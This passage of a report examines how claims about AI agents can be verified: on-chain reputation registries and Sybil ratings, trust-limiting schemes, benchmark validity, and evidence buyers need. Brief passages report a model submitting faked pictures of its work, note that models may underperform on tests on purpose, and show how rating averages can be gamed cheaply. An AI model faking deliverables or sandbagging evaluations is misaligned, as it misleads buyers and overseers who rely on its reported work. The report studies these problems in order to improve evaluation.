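Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two lower-fee blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
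| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no declared payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Rating accounts flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

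Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have never had a registration file, and providers registered almost half of all agents in batches. Many of the files are copies. For example, 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain, have the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

The share of working agents could be even lower than the 3%, 4% and 15% in the table. Xiong and colleagues describe the service endpoints as live in their summary, but they counted any agent whose file declared a service. But they also rejected any file whose type field didn't match the standard exactly, which may have excluded some working agents.

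The registries have grown a lot since May. In October 2026, ASPERN's *Overview*, a commercial dashboard that covers more blockchains, counted 941,317 registrations, 22% of which had a readable file.

### How reliable are the Sybil figures?

A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay fees, and another account usually sends it. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybils. They traced each rating account back to its first funder, then to that account's first funder, and so on, and flagged accounts that led back to the same source, even if they were on different chains.

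Shared funding suggests that accounts have the same owner but doesn't prove it. The team excluded funding sources that were smart contracts (programs that can hold money), but exchanges often pay thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account. The method can also miss Sybils whose owner funds each one separately or through a contract.

The largest groups look coordinated. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The main funding test excludes accounts funded by contracts, so it may have missed this group. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total.

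Coordinated ratings aren't always attempts to inflate a score. The 20 accounts gave a rating of 70 almost three quarters of the time, which is an unlikely way to promote an agent, and they may belong to an automated scoring service. Among agents on that chain that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ratings raised the median score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, removing them lowered it by 11 points, and by 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones buyers are most likely to consider.

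Payment proofs don't settle the question either. On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared payment, and 92.6% of them were from flagged accounts, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues could trace 669 of the payments, and all but one went to a single platform's escrow account. Either the Sybils were paying for jobs, perhaps from their own agents, or the funding test flagged genuine customers of that platform.

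The Sybil percentages are therefore better read as shares of accounts with suspicious funding than as counts of fake clients. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is a firmer finding because it doesn't depend on the funding test. Only 6.2% of the rating accounts on Base had made the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for individual web requests. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a buyer can't tell them from accounts that never used the agent.

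### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a reputation score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and the registry as deployed meets none of them.

| Condition | Problem in the registry | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Values include marks out of 5 and out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollars of revenue | A public list that gives each tag a unit and a range |
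| A few dishonest ratings can't move the score far | The score is a plain average, and a rating can be as large as 10³⁸ | A median or trimmed average, with a limit on each client's influence |
| Each rating reflects a real job | The registry requires no evidence | A verified payment or task for each rating, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without evidence |
| Faking a score costs more than it can earn | A rating costs a few cents at most | A deposit that dishonest raters lose, or more weight for clients who have paid more |

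They also recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, and a limit on the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

Tags were supposed to separate different measurements, but clients use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the middle half of ratings tagged "review" ranges from 4 to 86 because some clients scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

The plain average is easy to attack. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with one rating of

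(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

A buyer can block this attack by ignoring ratings outside the range 0 to 100. To raise the average to τ, the attacker then needs

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs just one more to reach 90. On all three chains, one extra rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

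Replacing the average with a median would help popular agents, but most agents have too few ratings to benefit. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, so five fake ones would outnumber the rest and cost about 1.4 cents. Providers could get around a proof-of-payment rule cheaply by paying themselves. Limiting the ratings from each funder would repeat the funding test's mistakes, including grouping together people who use the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues leave building and testing these fixes to others.

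The money at stake was small in May 2026. Among agents on Base to which the team could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but few people would go to much trouble for so little. The figure leaves out payments through escrow, so some agents earned more.

Even a score that met all four conditions would depend on clients' ability to judge the work. Some evidence suggests that current scores don't reflect skill. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. If the ratings measured ability, agents that scored well on one chain should usually have scored well on the other. The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. However, nearly all these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which would make a real relationship hard to detect.

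In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that, after statistical adjustments, more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations. This doesn't show that they do better work, because blockchain activity is cheap to produce.

### The proposers' response

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back, but they don't describe the reply. The proposers had already warned, in a version of the standard written before the launch, that Sybils could inflate the ratings of fake agents. Ethereum says the protocol's contribution is to "make signals public and use the same schema", and expects other people to build reputation systems on top of it.

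This is a fair defence of the design, since buyers are supposed to choose which clients to trust before they ask for an average. But a new buyer doesn't know any of the clients, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating the raters doesn't exist yet. A service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average, but that helps only its users.

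### The missing validation registry

The validation registry would be the natural place to record a test result, but there is no sign that it has gone live on a main network. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), dated 26 April, lists it only on test networks, where developers try out programs using currency that has no value. The working group was still finalising how to handle TEE reports. Xiong and colleagues found no live version by 13 May, and they still describe it as pending in the October copy of their paper. In June, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) added the other two registries to its own network but not this one.

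To request a check, the provider would choose a validator and publish a hash of the job's inputs and outputs. The validator would reply with a number from 0 to 100 and could link to its evidence. An auditor could use this to record the bug-fixing agent's test score, along with a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's report. A relying party would still have to find out who the validator was, because a provider could appoint a company it controls. The relying party would also need to know what the number meant, since a 90 could be a success rate or a grade for a single job.

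A developer in Ethereum's discussion thread about the standard describes a validator, AgentChain, that runs on a test network. A worker puts down a deposit and delivers a result, and anyone then has at least 24 hours to dispute it. Each round of a dispute narrows the disagreement to about an eighth of the remaining computation, so 11 rounds are enough to find one wrong step among four billion. The loser forfeits its deposit. The registry then records 100 if the worker was right and 0 if it was dishonest.

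A score of 100 from AgentChain would mean that the computation ran as specified, not that the bug fix works. To measure the agent's competence, the validator would have to grade the fix, for instance by running the maintainers' tests.

### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much money honest buyers can lose to dishonest providers, rather than trying to remove every fake rating. It replaces the reputation score with a network of links, each recording how much money one agent trusts another with. A buyer can pay a provider only if a chain of links between them has enough unused capacity to cover the payment.

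When the payment goes through, a program on the blockchain reserves that amount of capacity on every link in the chain. The capacity becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied, but is lost permanently if the buyer complains.

Suppose honest agents have only two links, worth $10 each, to accounts that a fraudster controls. Honest buyers then never have more than $20 at risk at once, because every payment they make to the fraudster's accounts has to cross one of those links. This holds even if the fraudster creates thousands of Sybils that trust one another with $1,000 each. The fraudster can raise the limit only by persuading honest agents to extend more trust.

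A dishonest buyer could try to use up honest agents' capacity by complaining about good work. The buyer first has to pay honest providers and rate them well to get the necessary links, and each false complaint uses up some of what the buyer gained. If a chain can have at most four links, each dollar the buyer has paid to honest providers lets it destroy at most three dollars of capacity between honest agents.

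In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 artificial Sybils. Losses stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which would be negligible for a $400 bug fix but too much for a web request that costs a few cents.

The guarantee depends on starting accounts, called TrustRoots, which Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A new provider gets its first link by paying a TrustRoot a fee. Someone has to choose the TrustRoots, so the market is less open than it appears.

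AgentValve doesn't measure competence. An agent that often failed would lose capacity as buyers complained, but only after those buyers had paid for bad work. As with other track records, an agent could also do well by taking only easy jobs.

### ERC-8126: five security checks and a risk score

Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8126*, add checks by outside companies to the identities in ERC-8004. Their standard has Final status, which means that its text is complete. A checking company reads the agent's registration file and carries out whichever of these checks apply:

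| What the company checks | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| The agent's token contract | Whether it exists and has known weaknesses |
| The picture in its registration file | Signs of tampering, and where the picture came from |
| Its code on the blockchain | Common security flaws |
| Its web address | Whether it responds, and whether the connection is secure |
| Its wallet | Whether it has a history or appears in databases of known threats |

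Each check gives a score from 0 (lowest risk) to 100, and the agent's overall risk score is their average. None of the checks gives the agent a task, so a bug-fixing agent could score 0 without ever having fixed a bug.

The average can also hide a serious danger. If the wallet belonged to a known thief and scored 100, but the other four checks scored 0, the overall score would be 20, which the standard classifies as "Low Risk". A buyer would be safer using the worst of the five scores than their average.

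The standard allows companies to post risk scores to the validation registry. Lower risk scores are better, but in the registry a score of 100 means that an agent passed. Unless the company converts the number, an agent with an excellent risk score of 5 will appear to have failed badly.

Cronian and Johnson promise zero-knowledge proofs of the results, but their sample code only illustrates the format. It gives every agent the same five scores, which average 24, and returns an ordinary hash in place of each proof. The standard recommends established proof systems for real use. Even those proofs wouldn't show that the company's checks were thorough. Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results, so a buyer has to trust the company's judgement. The checks could still warn a buyer about an insecure website or a wallet linked to past crime before the buyer pays.

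## Which claims about general-purpose models can be verified

A general-purpose model can write code, translate contracts and analyse data, and its provider may make claims about any of these abilities. The evidence needed to check a claim depends on how much the claim covers.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feat | "Our agent found an attack on HAWK" | A solution anyone can check, plus full logs to show the agent's part in it | Failed attempts and human help can stay hidden |
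| A success rate on a defined set of tasks | "It fixes 90% of the bugs users report in public Python projects" | A test on fresh tasks, with a grader that someone has checked | The cost of enough tasks, and grading errors |
| Reliability on a buyer's own work | "It will fix 90% of your bugs" | A trial on the buyer's own bugs | The buyer may have few bugs, and the agent may change |
| Broad ability | "It programs at expert level" | A success rate for each area, next to the rates of experts under the same limits | Nobody has an agreed list of areas |
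| Inability | "It can't carry out a cyberattack" | No practical test is enough | A better method may succeed where earlier ones failed |

Outsiders can already verify that a model has completed a particular task, or how often it succeeds on a defined set of tasks, if there is a trustworthy grader and the provider cooperates where necessary. A buyer can verify how reliably a model does the buyer's own work. Claims that a model has or lacks some broad ability have to be narrowed before anyone can check them.

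### Why breadth is hard

Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so testers rely on benchmarks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that people often treat benchmarks as evidence of broader capabilities. That inference has no statistical support, because a margin of error applies only to the population from which the tester drew the tasks, and a broad capability such as programming has no complete list of tasks to draw from.

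The choice of tasks can greatly change the score. Suppose an agent fixes 95% of bugs in websites, 60% in databases and 20% in hardware drivers. On a test with 80 website bugs, 15 database bugs and five driver bugs, it should score about 86%. With equal numbers of each, it should score about 58%. A provider could prove either score in zero knowledge, and neither mix is the right one for programming in general.

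A buyer can at least check whether a benchmark includes tasks like the buyer's own. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for questions related to a use the buyer describes. If the tool finds only a handful in a benchmark, that benchmark's overall score is weak evidence of how well a model will perform in that use.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the broadest tests of paid work. It includes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, game development and video animation, and these represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent passes a project if its work meets the standard a client would expect from a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, the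 highest result so far. The best score was 2.5% when the test came out about eight months earlier.

Even this test has only about ten projects per field on average. If an agent completed two of ten architecture projects, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate in architecture would run from about 3% to 56%. A provider that claimed expert ability in 20 fields would need a separate, large enough test for each field.

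Broad tests are also expensive to grade. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, reports that AI judges gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human judges gave it. On one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

### How well benchmark scores predict real work

In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer coding tasks than SWE-bench Verified. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the interruption to test whether Fable 5's higher score mattered in practice. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to a project and someone merges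 the accepted ones, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. When developers switched to a higher-scoring model in five other upgrades, the estimated change was −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

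These results don't rule out that the better model fixes more bugs. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already got about 93% of their changes merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. Fable 5 fails about a third fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Opus 4.8 (20% against 31%). If it had also cut unmerged changes by a third, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.5 points, which is within Hua's interval. The result from the five upgrades is more precise, but the developers there chose whether to switch, so other differences may have affected it.

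A merge is also a lenient test, because it mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. In Hua's sample of 2,019 changes, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

Independent reviewers reject many AI-written fixes that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, along with human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR treated a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%. Even on that scale, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 24 points.

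Some of the rejected fixes only had untidy code, while others broke something or didn't solve the problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites an audit of the top 30 SWE-bench agents that found that about one in five "solved" fixes were wrong. If maintainers accepted only half of the fixes that pass tests, an agent with a proved score of 90% would produce about 45 acceptable fixes per 100 bugs. But the newest model METR studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would solve many of the remaining problems.

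Results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 points |
| Remote Labor Index projects completed | 8.3% | 15.8% | 7.5 points |
| Changes merged within a week | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 1.4 points from access, possibly zero |

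Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus, although it had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. The freelance results fit that explanation, since Opus failed more than 90% of those projects, which left a better model plenty of room to improve. A higher benchmark score may therefore help a buyer a lot with harder work but not at all with routine bugs.

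The benchmark itself may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, which had become increasingly contaminated. OpenAI withdrew that advice after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score had reached 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. Others have tests that are too strict and reject correct work, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model lacked the ability.

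### Why inability is harder to show than ability

One genuine success proves that an agent can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester used a poor prompt, a small budget or a faulty test. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same uneven burden of proof between countries. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as it can prove it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. To show that it lacks a capability, it may have to give inspectors a great deal of evidence, and the inspectors still can't be sure it has no undeclared project.

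Harack and colleagues treat any capability test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, because users often keep discovering new capabilities for months after a model's release. For example, a tester who stopped after Claude's first runs on weakened AES could have concluded that the model was unable to improve on the best known attack. A model may also underperform on purpose during a test.

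More attempts help only to a limited extent. After 300 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1% for those tasks and that scaffold. For a dangerous ability, 1% may still be too high, because at that rate someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A different scaffold could also raise the rate.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests at the time generally could not rule out a given harmful capability. Providers can make the problem worse by claiming more than their evidence shows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises the claim that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because the evidence covered only harm through scheming in one setting.

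A narrower claim is easier to check. A provider could state that skilled testers, who were free to retrain the model and spend $1,000 per attempt, failed in all 300 attempts to get it to do a specified task. This wouldn't prove that the model can't do the task, but a reader would know how hard the testers had tried.

A provider can also show that an agent lacks access to something, even if its model has the skill to misuse it. If the bug-fixing agent has no network connection and no password for the customer's live database, it can't delete that database unless it breaks out of its isolation. The auditor can inspect the permissions and use attestation to confirm that those same settings are in use. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar approach for countries, based on the limited supply of computer chips. The more of a country's computing power inspectors can account for, the less the country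 can have left for a secret project.

### What outsiders can check with different access

Open weights allow the most thorough tests. Anyone can repeat a published test, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and keep a copy that the provider can't change. However, a finding that the model can't do something doesn't last, because someone else can download the model and train it to do it. Results from tests on the open weights also may not hold for a hosted version.

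With a hosted model, an outsider can measure a success rate through the ordinary interface but has to use new tasks each time. Fingerprinting can reveal many changes to the model, though an outsider needs the provider's cooperation to confirm exactly which model is running. A buyer's own trial works well because it measures the service the buyer will get. Tests meant to show that a model can't do something are weaker here, because the tester usually can't retrain the model freely and a safety filter may block an answer the model could give.

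Outsiders can check little about an unreleased model beyond the feats its provider announces. They can confirm a published solution, but an auditor can measure the model's success rate only if the provider grants access, perhaps inside an enclave. Even then, a buyer should be cautious, because the released product may be a different model, as it was with o3.

### How close the methods are to everyday use

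Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models after their release. The September 2026 taxonomy compares the research with what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered customers, according to documentation from May. The most relevant ratings for capability claims are:

| Method | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of test results | Deployable now | Vendors offer them, but readers have to trust whoever wrote the report |
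| Cryptographic evidence for test results | Requires research | No vendor provides it |
| Enclave attestation of a model's answers | Near-term, roughly 2–3 years | The hardware is ready, but no vendor offers this through its model interface |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers | Requires research, roughly 5–10 years | Proofs cost too much for the largest models, and no vendor offers them |
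| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research | Nobody has put one into production |

Ansari assigned the ratings. A second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed with Ansari on five. The scale measures how ready the technology is, not how well it resists cheating. Ansari found no method adequate if a state-level organisation runs the model and wants to deceive the verifier.

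The rating for enclaves seems right. Google's test with AVERI showed that a closed model can run in one, so the main obstacle is that vendors don't routinely offer this.

The newest systems weaken Ansari's case on zero-knowledge proofs. Ansari describes demonstrations on small models and costs "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability", but FlashProve can prove short answers from a very large model. At its measured cost, proving one random answer in 100 would add 72–94% to a provider's GPU costs, and proving one in 1,000 would add 7–9%.

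For agents, "requires research" is still a fair rating. FlashProve is a prototype, and a typical bug fix is far too long for it. But given the progress made in 2026, an estimate of five to ten years now seems long. Harack and colleagues thought major advances in zero-knowledge proofs could "completely upend" what states can verify.

### Three purchases of the same agent

A buyer should spend more on evidence when a wrong choice is expensive or hard to reverse. Three buyers of the bug-fixing agent would therefore need very different evidence.

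Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants an agent to repair a contact form, and a failed attempt would waste $50 of the owner's time. Even perfect information that let the owner choose an agent with a 95% success rate instead of one with 80% would save only $7.50 on average, so a special test isn't worth paying for. The owner can look for a free track record of similar jobs, make a backup, and hold the payment in escrow until the form works. The agent shouldn't get access to customers' payment details.

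A $50,000 contract might cover 500 bugs at $100 each. The buyer should pay for a trial on the first 50 bugs, which are in its own code and need fixing anyway. If two engineers each spend half an hour reviewing every fix, at $100 an hour, the review costs $5,000, or a tenth of the contract.

The buyer could continue only if the engineers accept at least 40 of the 50 fixes. An agent with a true acceptance rate of 60% would pass less than 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 90% would fail about 1% of the time. If the engineers accept 45, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 78% to 97%. That interval is wide, but it is based on the buyer's own code and its engineers' standards.

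The contract should let the buyer leave after the trial, require notice of any change to the model or tools, and include a guarantee against failed fixes. A zero-knowledge proof of the provider's public test score would probably cost more than the contract, and that score covers only other people's bugs.

If a hospital's software calculates drug doses, a bad fix could injure patients before anyone notices. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one in 1,000 of the agent's changes to introduce a dangerous fault. To show this with 95% confidence by testing the agent alone, experts would have to examine about 3,000 changes and find no dangerous faults.

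The agent needs less testing if experts review every change. If the reviewers catch at least 90% of dangerous faults, the agent can introduce them in up to 1% of its changes and the hospital will still meet its target. About 300 changes without a dangerous fault would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The hospital could test the reviewers by planting known faults in the code, and if they caught 29 out of 29, that would support the 90% figure with the same confidence. The planted faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, because reviewers may miss those even if they easily catch other kinds.

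The hospital should therefore pay for the reviewers, an independent test on a copy of its system with invented patient records, and attestation that the tested version is the one in use. For rules that programmers can state exactly, such as a maximum dose, it should also pay for a machine-checked proof that the code obeys them. The agent should not have permission to install its own changes, and the hospital needs a quick way to restore the previous version. If the provider won't keep the agent unchanged long enough for testing, the hospital should choose another provider.
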